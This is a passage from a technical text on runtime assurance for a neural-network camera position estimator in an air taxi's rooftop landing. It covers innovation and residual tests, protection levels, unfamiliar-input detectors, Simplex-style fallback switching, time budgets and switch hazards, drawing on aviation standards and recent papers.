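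The test is stricter when the prediction is more accurate. In the earlier example, the network's position was 3 metres off, but it reported a standard deviation of half a metre. The prediction had a standard deviation of 2 metres, so q = 9 / (4 + 0.25), or 2.1, and the wrong position passes easily. If the prediction were accurate to half a metre, q would be 9 / (0.25 + 0.25) = 18 and the monitor would reject the position. But the prediction is least accurate after a period of poor satellite reception, when the aircraft needs the camera most.

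Rejection also makes the next test easier to pass, because the filter's uncertainty grows while it runs on inertial data alone. Once the standard deviation rises from half a metre to one metre, the same 3-metre error gives q = 9 / 1.25 = 7.2, which is below the threshold. If the network keeps outputting the same wrong position, the filter can therefore eventually accept it.

Slow drift is a more serious weakness, because the filter follows it. Suppose a filter for one coordinate has a constant gain of 0.1, and the camera's position error grows by 0.1 metres per update, perhaps because a reflection slides across the image as the aircraft descends. Each update moves the estimate by a tenth of the innovation. The estimate falls behind until the innovation reaches 1 metre, at which point each correction equals the 0.1 metres by which the error grows. From then on, the innovation stays constant.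 At ten updates a second, with no other sensor correcting the filter, the figures are as follows:

| Time (s) | Camera error (m) | Innovation (m) | Error of the estimate (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.65 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 0.88 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 4.0 | 0.99 | 3.1 |
| 10 | 10.0 | 1.00 | 9.1 |

After four seconds, the error is as large as the clearance beside the pad. If the camera's stated standard deviation is 1 metre, an innovation of 1 metre gives a q of about 0.9, which is ordinary.

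Averaging helps because innovations normally vary in sign, whereas these all have the same sign. An average over the last 20 innovations would cross a 99.9 per cent limit after roughly three seconds, with the estimate about 2 metres off. Slower drifts cause larger errors before an average reveals them. At a fifth of that speed, a drift would take about 30 seconds to cross the limit, and the estimate would by then be almost 6 metres off. These figures assume that errors are independent, but those in urban satellite positions are not. Panda and Guo point out that filters which adjust their trust in a sensor based on its innovations often react only after large errors have entered the estimate. *Cross-Layer Reliability Assessment of Learning-Enabled UAV Navigation through Adversarial Edge-Case Discovery* (Panda, 2026) reports simulations in which errors small enough to pass an estimator's consistency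 tests still seriously degraded navigation.

A second source of position with different weaknesses is the best protection against drift. Another option is to check for contradictions within a single camera image, using a method from satellite navigation.

### Integrity monitoring in satellite navigation

A satellite with a faulty clock transmits a signal that otherwise looks normal. Receivers detect such faults with receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM), which relies on spare measurements. A receiver must calculate four unknowns: its three coordinates and the error of its own clock. Four satellites are enough for that but leave no spare measurement to check the result against. With five or more, the receiver can find the position that best fits all the measurements and then calculate how far each one differs from that fit. If these differences, called residuals, are too large for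 ordinary noise, at least one measurement is faulty.

Beyer Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues (2026), in *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation*, set out the calculation in a form that also suits cameras. With every measurement scaled by its expected noise,

z = Hx + v + f

where x contains the unknowns, v is the noise and f is a fault. The residuals after the best fit are

r = (I − HH†)(v + f)

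H†, the pseudo-inverse of H, gives the best-fitting x. The product HH† picks out the part of an error that a change of position could also have caused. This part shifts the computed position but leaves no residual. Only the rest of the error appears in r, and the monitor rejects the measurements if the length of r exceeds a threshold.

A moderate fault can therefore pass the test. To account for this, RAIM calculates a protection level, a bound on the position error that holds with a specified probability even if the test has missed a fault. The designers of an operation set an alert limit, the largest position error the operation can tolerate. While the protection level is below the alert limit, the aircraft may use the position. Otherwise the system counts as unavailable, even if the actual error is small. An error that exceeds the alert limit but passes the test is called hazardous misleading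 information.

The aircraft has about three metres to spare on each side during the rooftop descent. If gusts can push the aircraft up to a metre off its intended path, the alert limit for sideways position has to be about two metres.

### From satellites to runway corners

Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, applied the residual test to a neural network. Their camera looks at a runway during the approach, and the network locates the runway's four corners in the image. The check works as follows:

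1. For each corner, the network outputs a horizontal and a vertical pixel coordinate, with a standard deviation for each.
2. A conventional solver finds the camera pose that fits the corners best, giving less weight to the uncertain ones.
3. The program calculates where the corners should appear in the image from that pose, using the runway's known dimensions.
4. It divides the differences between the expected and the reported coordinates by their standard deviations, squares them and adds them up.
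5. If the sum exceeds a threshold, the monitor rejects the whole set of corners.

Four corners provide 8 measurements, and a pose has 6 unknowns, three for position and three for attitude. This leaves 2 spare measurements, so the sum of squared normalized residuals should follow a chi-squared distribution with 2 degrees of freedom as long as the errors match the stated uncertainties.

In this case, the probability that noise alone pushes the sum above the threshold T is e^(−T/2), so a false-alarm rate of 0.001 requires T = −2 ln 0.001 = 13.8. At 30 independent images a second, that rate produces a false alarm about every 33 seconds. If the designers will accept only one false alarm in a thousand one-minute descents, which contain 1.8 million images, the threshold rises to about 28.8. Residuals can then be about 1.4 times as large before the monitor reacts. In practice, successive images are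 similar, so false alarms would come in clusters.

The network learned its standard deviations from its own errors. For one coordinate with error e and stated standard deviation σ, the usual training penalty is

e² / (2σ²) + ln σ

A small σ makes the first term large when the network is wrong, while a large σ increases the second term every time. The penalty is lowest when σ matches the typical size of the error. If this works, the uncertainties are calibrated, meaning that a 90 per cent range contains the true value 90 per cent of the time. The uncertainties also have to be small when the image is clear, because a network could output the same large uncertainty for every image and still be calibrated on average.

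The researchers used 10,093 training and 1,261 validation images from LARD, a public collection of runway approaches. They tried three standard networks, whose mean errors were 0.80, 0.65 and 0.50 pixels. With a more conventional output stage, the same networks were off by 1.46, 2.50 and 10.59 pixels. All the models processed 30 to 60 images a second on a consumer laptop.

These errors may be too low. Valentin and colleagues describe a random split between training and validation images. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) worked with the same collection in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*. They warn that images of one runway are too similar for a random split, so they kept all the images of each runway on the same side.

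The stated uncertainties matched the errors well but were slightly too small, and Valentin and colleagues suggest increasing them by about 20 per cent for safety-critical use. If the true errors are 20 per cent larger than stated, the test's sum of squares is 1.44 times too large. At a threshold of 13.8, this raises the false-alarm rate from 0.001 to about 0.008, or one false alarm every four seconds.

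They also consider it safer to state uncertainties that are slightly too large than too small. This is true for the navigation filter, which then gives the camera less weight. It is less clear for the residual test, because dividing by a larger standard deviation shrinks every residual and lets larger faults through.

The network sometimes places the far end of the runway too close. To test fault detection, the researchers imitated this mistake by moving the far corners 184 metres in every validation image, then recalculated the sums. No camera pose fits corners like these, and the results were clearly separate from those for the unaltered images, which closely followed the theoretical distribution. This is good evidence that the method catches a gross error at one end of the runway, but it doesn't show how small an error the method can detect or how often a network makes errors of this kind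 in flight.

Valentin and colleagues identify correlated errors as the test's main limit. The test gets weaker as the errors of the corners become more correlated, and it cannot detect perfectly correlated errors at all. For example, if the camera is 20 metres directly above the pad and has a focal length of 1,000 pixels, shifting all four corners by 150 pixels in the same direction produces exactly the image that an aircraft 3 metres to one side would record. The shifted corners still match the pad's shape, so every residual is zero. The same happens if the network finds the corners of a neighbouring pad with identical markings. The innovation test may catch that mistake if the filter's prediction is accurate enough to tell the two pads apart.

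This method would also change the interface contract. The monitor needs corners to check, so the message has to include all eight pixel coordinates and their uncertainties, not only a position. The monitor can take the pose from the message instead of solving for it, calculate where the pad's corners should appear, and add up the squared differences from the reported ones. If the estimator's pose isn't the best fit, the sum can only be larger, so a mistake in the estimator's solver makes rejection more likely. A fixed calculation of this size should fit easily into the monitor's 2-millisecond window.

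### Protection levels from a camera

The 2025 method detects faults but gives no bound on the error when it detects none. Beyer Bruvik and colleagues added one. For each direction j, the protection level is

PL_j = g_j λ + k σ_j

The first term covers an undetected fault. λ is the size of a fault, measured by its residual, that the test misses with the highest probability the designers allow. The slope g_j converts this residual into metres of position error for the most harmful corner and fault direction. The second term covers ordinary noise, and σ_j is the standard deviation of the position in direction j.

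Their example calculates k and λ for a total allowed risk of 10⁻⁵, split equally between noise and faults. The noise share of 5 × 10⁻⁶ makes k about 4.6. For faults, the example assumes that each corner is wrong with probability 10⁻⁴, so about 4 images in 10,000 contain a faulty corner. To stay within the fault share, the test can miss at most 5 × 10⁻⁶ / (4 × 10⁻⁴), or one in 80, of these faults. With a false-alarm rate of 10⁻⁵, which corresponds to a threshold of 23, λ is about 7.

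They applied this to a simulated runway 3 kilometres long and 50 metres wide, with pixel noise that had a standard deviation of 1 pixel per coordinate. At a distance of 2 kilometres, the protection level was over 700 metres along the approach and tens of metres sideways and vertically. The level along the approach was larger because the runway's appearance changes little as the aircraft moves towards it, and a change in pitch looks almost the same as a change in distance.

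Taking the attitude from another source, such as the inertial unit, reduced the protection levels roughly tenfold, to under 140 metres along the approach, about 2.5 metres sideways and about 6 metres vertically. These figures are somewhat optimistic because they assume the attitude is known exactly. Adding points on the runway's edges also reduced the protection level along the approach, which at 1 kilometre fell from over 400 metres with 4 points to under 26 metres with 30.

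The geometry is much better over a rooftop pad. From 20 metres up, with the same focal length of 1,000 pixels, each pixel covers 2 centimetres of the roof. Attitude error probably matters more than pixel noise there, since one degree shifts the computed position by 35 centimetres. A sideways protection level below the two-metre alert limit therefore seems achievable, but only for the faults that the calculation includes.

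With four corners and six unknowns, the method can allow for only one faulty corner at a time. Glare, rain on the lens or a long shadow can affect several corners together, but the example treats faults as independent, which puts the probability of two at once at about 6 × 10⁻⁸. If one fault in ten involved a second corner, that probability would be 4 × 10⁻⁵, four times the entire risk allowance.

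Neural networks that locate points in images also have no established fault rate. Years of monitoring provide one for satellites, but the 10⁻⁴ in the example is an assumption. Beyer Bruvik and colleagues say that anyone using these protection levels in operation would first have to bound the fault rate of the actual network and validate its uncertainties. They plan to do this with real runway images. *PASS* (2026) describes a simulator for developing such methods. It generates matching camera and inertial data along with the aircraft's true position. A simulator can be used to test whether a protection level holds for the faults its developers thought of, but establishing the fault rate requires real images.

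### When the stated uncertainty fails

Both the filter and the residual test depend on the network's uncertainty estimates. In *From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions*, Klushyn, Rivero Sesma and colleagues (2026) added uncertainty outputs to an already trained network. They left the original network unchanged, so the corner positions stayed exactly the same. Changing the network may require a developer to validate it again for certification. The extra outputs increased computation by 4 to 16 per cent.

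On runway images, the uncertainties of the corners matched the actual errors well, but the uncertainties of the aircraft position calculated from those corners were less accurate. The researchers attribute this partly to distance, because small pixel errors at long range have a disproportionate effect on position, which the usual linear approximation misses. The calculation also assumes that the camera's calibration and mounting are perfect. A developer therefore has to check the uncertainty of the position itself, because the navigation filter uses it.

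Klushyn and colleagues also ran the network on a foggy approach to Charlotte airport, which differed from its training images. The network failed in several frames, and its uncertainties did not consistently increase. A navigation filter would have given those wrong positions too much weight. They conclude that calibrated uncertainties are not a complete safety signal and call for separate checks for unfamiliar inputs or navigation integrity.

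Discarding the most uncertain corners, as recommended for improving the position estimate, can also conflict with the residual test. If only three corners remain and the monitor has to determine a full pose, it has six measurements for six unknowns. Any three corners then fit some pose, which leaves no residual to test.

### Detecting unfamiliar conditions

Good results on test images are weak evidence of how well a neural network will handle images of a different kind. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), a joint report by EASA and the Swiss avionics company Daedalean, therefore describes checking that inputs fit the distribution identified during development as an "essential prerequisite" for any performance guarantee.

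The simplest check is whether the aircraft is inside the operational design domain. Dario and colleagues built such a monitor for a network that finds runways. It accepts an image only if the aircraft is between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway, on a descent path between 2.2 and 3.8 degrees, and within set limits for its sideways angle and attitude. Rules like these are easy to verify and also useful during development. When the researchers applied the same limits to the 12,212 training images, only 64 per cent met them.

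However, their design domain also requires clear daylight without fog or rain, and the monitor couldn't check this because the images came without weather data. The researchers later added artificial fog, blur, noise and changes in brightness to the test images. None of this altered the recorded position or attitude, so the monitor couldn't detect it. Its position data would also come from a satellite receiver or something similar, which is acceptable for a range of several miles but less so for deciding whether an air taxi is above the correct one of two neighbouring pads.

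For the rooftop descent, the rules could include a list of approved pads, limits on height and descent angle, and a minimum reported visibility. The monitor could also calculate the sun's position and exclude the hours when it is low enough to cause glare or long shadows. This rule would reject many usable images, but the monitor could apply it without analysing the image.

Other detectors examine the image itself. Dario and colleagues measured the brightness, saturation, variety of pixel values and amount of edges in each training image, and recorded the usual range of each property. Their detector flags any image outside one of these ranges. It works well for fog, which reduces contrast, but it may miss a railing's shadow on a clear afternoon because the shadow may hardly change any of the four properties. Each range also adds false alarms. If each excludes 1 per cent of normal images,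 the four together can reject up to 4 per cent. At 30 images a second, that is more than one false alarm every second.

Other detectors monitor the network's internal values. Dario and colleagues recorded the ranges of these values when the network was right, and flagged images that produced values outside them. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, Valentin, Beyer Bruvik and colleagues (2026) tried to make such a detector easier to inspect. They broke down a network's internal activity into 512 recurring patterns, some corresponding to runway edges and markings and others to the visual style of a particular image source. A simple formula then checked for about 34 of these patterns, most of them related to the runway. Given one suitable and one unsuitable image, the formula ranked them correctly 96 per cent of the time.

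This test was easy because the unsuitable images were crops that contained none of the runway's corners, so the formula learned to detect a missing runway, not a misplaced corner. On test images, the same network had a median error of 1.9 pixels and a mean error of 4.4 pixels. Errors above 2 pixels can put the computed position hundreds of metres off on a typical approach. Most of the test images contained a clearly recognisable runway, so a detector of missing runways would probably accept them.

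Nearly all the detectors that examine images or internal values learn their limits from data, so, like the estimator, they are hard to trace to requirements. A detector trained on the same images as the estimator may also fail on the same unfamiliar image, which weakens any claim that the two are independent.

Learned detectors can still be useful if they can only reject positions. The monitor would accept a position only if it passes the contract checks, the innovation test, the residual test and the rules of the design domain, all of which developers can specify and verify conventionally. A learned detector could then reject a position that passed all of these. If the detector breaks, the aircraft either loses the use of the camera's position unnecessarily or has the same protection as it would without the detector.

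Each additional veto makes the camera less available, though. The filter can easily bridge a single rejected image with inertial data, but a long run of rejections close to the roof forces the aircraft to switch to its fallback, even if every rejection is a false alarm.

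## Switching to a fallback

When the monitor stops accepting the camera's position, flight control still needs a position and may need a different manoeuvre. These come from the fallback, a function or manoeuvre that developers have assured by conventional means, such as navigation without the camera or a climb away from the roof. Runtime assurance combines a monitor, a switch and a fallback to limit the harm a less trusted function can do.

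Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, trace the idea to Seto and colleagues, who proposed the name Simplex architecture in 1998, and to a 2001 paper by the computer scientist Lui Sha, who used it in an aerospace setting. Nesti and colleagues used this design for their pendulum and rover. Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation supervised by Sha, describes using it more broadly to combine two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other.

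Switching to a fallback is easy when the task is sorting a list. A fast, complicated program sorts the list, a short program checks the result, and a slow but proven program redoes the work if the check fails. Switching is harder in an air taxi because no short program can check a position as conclusively as the order of a list, and the aircraft keeps moving while the fallback starts.

The standards organisation ASTM turned the method into an aviation standard, F3269, with its *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (2017). The current edition, F3269-21, is titled *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021). The committee wrote it for unmanned aircraft but expects it may also suit parts of crewed ones. The basic design has changed little since Sha's work. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems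 with Foundation Models* (2026), Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues still propose a Simplex architecture as the layer that protects a system while it runs.

### One pass through the switch

F3269 surrounds the less trusted function with four assured parts: an input manager, a safety monitor, a switch and at least one recovery function, which is the fallback. In the rooftop descent, one pass works as follows:

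1. The input manager collects the estimator's message and the inertial and satellite data. It removes values that are out of range, compares the sources with each other, and attaches an accuracy and a delay to each value.
2. The monitor runs its checks and selects exactly one source of position.
3. The switch passes on that source. It accepts selections only from the monitor.
4. If the monitor has selected the fallback, the fallback's output has to be ready at that moment, so the fallback must already be running.
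5. The monitor keeps checking, and may later select the camera again or move to a different fallback.

The fallback may use only assured data. Under the standard, this could include camera positions that have passed the input manager's checks, but a slow drift can pass those checks, and a navigation filter that has followed the drift for several seconds is a poor starting point for a recovery. The flight computer should therefore run a second copy of the filter that never receives the camera's positions. Its estimate is less precise, but an error in the network can't affect it.

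A designer also has to establish where the whole arrangement works. ASTM defines the coverage as

D_RTA = (D_RF1 ∪ D_RF2 ∪ …) ∩ (D_M1 ∪ D_M2 ∪ …)

Each D_RF is the set of operating points at which one fallback can keep the aircraft safe, and each D_M is the set at which one monitor can detect misbehaviour. A point is covered only if both a fallback and a monitor work there. If no monitor can recognise misplaced corners in fog, fog is outside the coverage, even if the aircraft could easily climb away from the roof. The designer must then either develop another monitor or prohibit operation in those conditions, as Nagarajan and colleagues explain.

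### The recoverable set

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two sets of states. The constraint set contains every state that currently breaks no safety rule. The recoverable set, which the paper calls the safe set, contains only the states from which the fallback can keep the aircraft within the rules. In the paper's example, a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour is in the constraint set because it has not hit anything yet, but it is outside the recoverable set because its brakes can no longer prevent the crash.

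For an aircraft moving sideways towards an obstacle, the boundary follows from the stopping distance. If the obstacle is at distance d and the fallback can slow the aircraft at a rate a, the highest recoverable speed is

v = √(2ad)

With 2 metres available and a deceleration of 1.5 metres per second squared, the aircraft can stop in time from a speed of up to about 2.4 metres per second. A fallback that brakes more gently would have a smaller recoverable set, so the set depends on the fallback as well as the aircraft.

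Developers can calculate the set of recoverable states before the flight and store its boundary, which makes the check in the air very fast. But the calculation is difficult for complex vehicles, and the methods that work for them tend to exclude many recoverable states. Alternatively, the monitor can simulate the fallback from the current state during the flight and check that the simulated path breaks no rule and ends in a condition already known to be safe. This adapts better to changing surroundings, but the prediction becomes less accurate the further ahead it goes.

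Hobbs and colleagues give a vehicle at rest, including a hovering one, as a typical safe end condition, but an electric aircraft can hover only until its battery runs down. In their spacecraft example, they treat remaining fuel as part of the state and running out as a violation. A monitor for an air taxi should treat battery charge the same way.

Peterson and colleagues worked out such regions for the automatic landing of a hypothetical air taxi. One boundary was the vortex ring state, in which a rotor descends into its own downwash and loses lift. They also calculated the states from which the aircraft could reach a chosen end state within two seconds. Near a roof, these limits rule out a rapid descent as an escape.

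### A time budget for the descent

The aircraft keeps moving while the monitor detects the fault, the switch selects the fallback and the motors respond. The stopping distance doesn't include this movement. F3269 requires the designer to count all the time from the sensor's input to the end of the recovery. It also sets an outer and an inner limit. Crossing the outer limit counts as a failure of the runtime assurance system, so the monitor must trigger the fallback at the inner limit, which leaves enough time to recover.

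Suppose the network suddenly reports a position several metres to one side, and flight control starts moving the aircraft in the wrong direction. The budget might look like this:

| Step | Time (ms) |
|---|---|
| The camera takes an image, the network processes it and the monitor reads the result | 80 |
| Two more images confirm the fault | 200 |
| The switch changes the source and flight control issues a new command | 20 |
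| The motors respond and the aircraft tilts the other way | 400 |
| Total before the aircraft starts to slow down | 700 |

The 80 milliseconds come from the processor schedule described earlier, while the 400 are an assumption. The sideways distance that the aircraft needs is then

d = 0.7v + v² / (2 × 1.5)

The aircraft needs about 1 metre to stop when moving sideways at 1 metre per second, about 2.7 metres at 2 metres per second, and about 5.1 metres at 3 metres per second. To stop within the two metres left beside the pad after allowing for gusts, it can't move sideways faster than about 1.6 metres per second. Without the delay, the limit was 2.4 metres per second.

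Flight control can enforce this speed limit close to the roof. The limit also applies during the 700 milliseconds, so the aircraft can't speed up while the monitor is confirming the fault. The calculation leaves no margin for ordinary position error, so a real limit would have to be lower.

F3269 allows a human to act as the fallback, but if a pilot needed two seconds to notice the movement and react, the aircraft would travel 3.2 metres at the capped speed before it began to slow down. The pilot is better suited to choosing where to divert.

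The aircraft also needs height to stop a descent. If it is descending at 1.5 metres per second and accelerates upward at 1.5 metres per second squared, then with the same delay it sinks another 1.8 metres before it starts to climb. Below about 2 metres it would touch the pad before it could climb, so the fallback there has to be to complete the landing.

This budget covers only sudden errors. In the earlier example of a drifting camera position, averaging the innovations revealed the fault after roughly three seconds, when the estimate was already about 2 metres off. That error uses up the whole allowance before the switch begins. The aircraft needs a second source of position that reveals the drift sooner, because a faster switch would hardly help.

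Switching too early also causes problems. The American F-16 fighter has an automatic system that pulls the aircraft up before it hits the ground. In a 1995 study to set the system's timing, test pilots dived towards the ground and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the designers concluded that pilots would not consider a recovery a nuisance if it started with less than 1.5 seconds to spare. One pilot thought a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn the system off.

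### Fallbacks and their limits

An air taxi has several fallbacks, each suited to a different part of the descent.

| Fallback | Advantage | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Inertial coasting | Works in any light or weather | Error grows quickly |
| Satellite and inertial navigation | Error does not grow without bound | Poor accuracy between towers |
| Radio or optical aids at the pad | Can give a precise position without a neural network | Needs equipment at every pad; reflections, glare or rain can interfere |
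| Hover | Provides time to recover or decide | Uses a lot of energy and still needs a position to hold |
| Climb and divert | Takes the aircraft away from the roof | Needs energy, a clear path and another pad |

Inertial coasting means continuing without any position fixes. Its error grows as

e(t) = e₀ + v₀t + ½bt²

where e₀ and v₀ are the position and velocity errors at the start and b is the error in acceleration. Besides the sensor's own bias, b includes the effect of attitude error, because a tilted sensor mistakes part of gravity for sideways acceleration. A tilt error of a tenth of a degree adds 0.017 metres per second squared.

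With a starting error of 0.3 metres, a velocity error of 0.1 metres per second and a total b of 0.03 metres per second squared, the position error reaches the two-metre alert limit after about 8 seconds. A descent from 5 metres at 1.5 metres per second takes only 3.3 seconds, and the error at touchdown is about 0.8 metres. Coasting is therefore a good fallback for the last few metres if the estimator crashes.

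Coasting is less suitable if the estimator has been giving wrong positions, since it then starts from a wrong estimate. In that case the aircraft should use the filter that never received the camera's data. Between the towers, this filter might have a standard deviation of 2 metres, so its error would exceed the alert limit nearly a third of the time. That is too inaccurate for landing on this pad. It may be accurate enough for a climb, because the aircraft clears the edge of the roof within seconds and the towers are probably further away. The choice of fallback depends on what went wrong and how high the aircraft is.

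Equipment at the landing pad could let the aircraft land without the network. A radio system can measure the aircraft's distance to several beacons, and a conventional program can find bright lights arranged in a known pattern. But if that program uses the same camera as the network, a dirty lens disables both.

Energy limits hovering and diverting. Suppose the air taxi arrives with 40 kilowatt-hours of usable energy and draws 500 kilowatts in a hover and 150 in cruise. A diversion with 45 seconds of climb, three minutes of cruise and a one-minute vertical landing takes about 22 kilowatt-hours. This leaves 18, enough to hover above the first pad for a little over two minutes. After that, the aircraft is outside the recoverable set even if it hasn't moved, because it can still hover but can no longer reach the second pad. A nearly empty battery may also be unable to deliver full hover power,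 which would shorten the time further.

False alarms are more serious given these figures, because after one diversion the aircraft has at most 18 kilowatt-hours left, which is not enough for another. If one descent in a thousand ends in a false alarm and the alarms are independent, two in a row happen once in a million flights. That is far too often if the second could lead to a catastrophic failure condition. Fog or low sun could also affect both pads and make a second alarm much more likely. The safer plan is to divert to a large, open site where the aircraft can land without the camera.

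### Changing over without a jolt

The camera-based position and the fallback's position will rarely agree exactly. If the position estimate jumps by 2 metres when the source changes, flight control responds to a sudden 2-metre error. With a position gain K_p of 1 per second squared, it commands an extra 2 metres per second squared of sideways acceleration, which requires a tilt of about 11 degrees while the aircraft is close to the roof. F3269 requires designers to prevent such harmful transients.

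Flight control can blend the two positions over a few seconds, but this keeps some of the suspect position in use. For a climb, it can instead take the fallback's current position as the new reference, so the difference between the two starts at zero. It should also reset the integral term, which may contain seconds of accumulated correction for a false error.

Repeated switching, or chattering, is another problem. Suppose the monitor rejects the camera whenever its protection level exceeds 2 metres and accepts it again as soon as the level drops below that. If the level fluctuates around 2 metres, the source could change with every image, ten times a second. Hysteresis prevents this by setting a stricter condition for returning to the camera than for leaving it. For instance, the monitor could accept the camera again only after the level has stayed below 1.5 metres for 20 images.

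Hobbs and colleagues call a system latched if it stays with the fallback until a separate release condition holds. The F-16 system holds its manoeuvre until the flight path is clear of the ground, and Nesti and colleagues' pendulum also had a release condition. In an air taxi, the filter could start using the camera's position again during the same descent, subject to hysteresis. Once the aircraft has started to climb away, however, it should complete the climb and begin a new approach, because reversing a climb a few metres above a roof creates another risky transition.

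### Seven ways to arrange the monitor

*Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues, 2023) compares runtime assurance with other ways of building a safe system around a neural network. Some of these approaches come from conventional avionics and others from self-driving cars.

| Pattern | How it works | Where the monitor gets its inputs | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
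| Active monitor | A monitor marks bad outputs as invalid | From the network's inputs, which it uses to judge the output | Simple range checks may be insufficient, and a better monitor is harder to verify |
| Backup | The network reports its own failure and a backup takes over | No separate monitor | There is little evidence that networks can diagnose themselves |
| Monitor with backup | A monitor switches to a conventional backup | From the network's inputs, its outputs or a separate sensor | Assuring the monitor may not be much cheaper than assuring the network |
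| Runtime assurance | Assured monitors, a switch and alternatives surround the network | From trusted inputs and the network's outputs or behaviour | The monitors have to detect every relevant failure in all conditions |
| Value overriding | A safe value replaces an uncertain output | From the network's stated uncertainty | The network may be confidently wrong |
| Function modification | A fixed calculation adds a margin to every output | From the network's outputs; there may be no separate monitor | It cannot correct a missed detection |
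| Input partitioning | Each input goes either to the network or to a conventional channel | From the inputs, and sometimes from checks on outputs | The network is the only channel for its share of inputs, so it needs full assurance |

The combined monitor and backup can take three forms, which differ in what the monitor observes. A monitor that observes the network's inputs must be able to identify which ones lead to bad outputs. One that observes only the outputs avoids this requirement, but its developers have to define a safe output without referring to the image. It may also compare an output with an expectation from a different time. A monitor with a separate sensor can check for conditions such as low light, if the developers know which conditions degrade the network.

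Value overriding works best for quantities with an obvious worst case. If a car's network gives an uncertain estimate of road friction, the car can use the value for ice instead. A position has no obvious worst case, because an error to the left is as dangerous as one to the right. The minimum uncertainty in the interface contract suits the idea better because it overrides the uncertainty and leaves the position unchanged. Fenn and colleagues also object to versions of this pattern that reduce safety margins when the situation seems less risky. They consider this contrary to aviation's fail-safe principles, which include margins for unforeseen conditions.

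The example of function modification is enlarging the box that a network draws around a detected object. The designers used the overlap between the network's boxes and the real objects in training to prove how much larger the box must be to contain the object. But the proof requires some overlap, so it does not apply to objects that the network misses completely.

Runtime assurance is the best developed of these patterns for aviation, and Fenn and colleagues accept that the evidence for it there is compelling. They are less confident about neural networks. For the most critical functions, current practice requires a minimum assurance level for the network itself, monitors that detect all its failure conditions in every operating condition, and assurance that none of these failures can disable the monitor. Partitioning can help protect the monitor, but Fenn and colleagues consider it unclear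 whether anyone can meet the other two requirements. The slow drift in the camera's position supports their doubt, because the ordinary innovation test misses this known failure.

The boundary around the network also depends on which images the monitor receives. If a developer tries to save work by giving the monitor images that the estimator has already processed, the processing software will need the same assurance as the monitor.

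### Separate sensors or shared ones

A separate sensor protects the monitor from faults in the camera. But in a 2020 paper, Susmit Jha, John Rushby and Natarajan Shankar argued against giving monitors their own perception. They wrote that the primary system's perception "will surely be better resourced and more capable than those of the monitors". A monitor with weaker perception may overrule a correct primary system or miss what the primary system could have detected. In their alternative, called model-centred assurance, the monitor uses the same input channels as the primary system to build a model of the surroundings. Fenn and colleagues describe the proposal but leave assessing it for aviation to future work.

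The argument is strongest for open-ended perception, such as recognising pedestrians in a street, where a cheap sensor is a poor check. Checking a position above a known pad is a narrower task. A satellite receiver can't guide the aircraft onto the pad between the towers, but it can still reveal an error of 10 metres. Sharing the camera also has a weakness, because if it is mounted at the wrong angle, the network and a monitor that uses the same images may both produce the same wrong position.

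The rooftop monitor can use both tests, because the residual test relies on the camera's image and the innovation test relies on inertial and satellite data. The innovation test's prediction should come from the filter that never received the camera's positions, so that the test is independent.

### Trials on a taxiway

*Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) presented an early demonstration by Collins Aerospace of runtime assurance around a neural network. The network used camera images to estimate an aircraft's distance from the centreline of a runway or taxiway, and the steering followed that estimate.

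Three conventional monitors estimated the same distance. The preferred one integrated satellite velocity measurements. Another used ordinary image processing to find the centreline. It corrected the satellite monitor's position and took over if that monitor was unavailable or less accurate. If both were unavailable, an inertial monitor continued from the last good estimate. The system always used the monitor with the highest confidence. It also checked whether the image resembled the network's training data to help decide when the aircraft could resume normal taxiing.

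If the predicted position was too far from the centreline, the two-stage fallback slowed or stopped the aircraft. Slowing down shortened the stopping distance and gave the network and monitors time to improve their estimates, which avoided unnecessary stops on the runway.

To produce errors on purpose, the engineers trained one network only on morning images and tested it at 4 p.m. They trained another only on afternoon images and tested it at noon. The monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe in the demonstrations. These were individual runs with deliberately poor networks, so they give little evidence of how often the monitors would miss a subtler error. Cofer also asked whether monitors and fallbacks can be easier to verify than the network.

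An aircraft on the ground can stop and wait, but the closest an air taxi can come to this is descending more slowly, which uses about 0.14 kilowatt-hours of the reserve for every extra second at the assumed hover power. *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* (He and Schumann, 2024) later continued this line of work on the ground by combining runtime monitoring with a statistical analysis of a similar network.

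### Hazards of the switch itself

Switching to a fallback can cause an accident even if every component works as designed. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) examines a proposed flight test for such problems. In the test, a neural network would fly one aircraft into formation with a piloted one, while runtime assurance prevented collisions and kept the network's aircraft inside a permitted area.

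The test aircraft was to have several layers of protection. A filter would change the network's commands only as much as needed to keep the aircraft within its limits, which is gentler than switching to a fallback. The sideways speed cap over the roof works similarly. If the aircraft left a restricted range of flight conditions, a second monitor would turn off both the network and the filter. A safety pilot on board could take control at any time.

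Their method examines each command in a system and asks how it could be unsafe. Applied to the rooftop switch, it gives four kinds of hazard:

- The monitor commands a climb in the wrong situation, such as when the battery has too little energy for a diversion.
- The monitor does not command a climb when the position is wrong.
- The command comes too late for the aircraft to stop before the edge of the roof.
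- The fallback ends too soon, and the camera's position returns while the reflection that caused the error is still visible.

Only some of these failures come from a missed detection. A test that counts the bad positions the monitor rejects would not reveal a climb with too little energy or a premature return.

### Proving the monitor's code

A software mistake in the monitor could make this protection useless. Developers at NASA write some monitors in Copilot, a specialised language in which a short specification describes the condition to detect. A compiler translates the specification into C, which is common in embedded systems. For the air taxi, a specification could average the last 20 innovations and trigger a warning if the average exceeds a limit.

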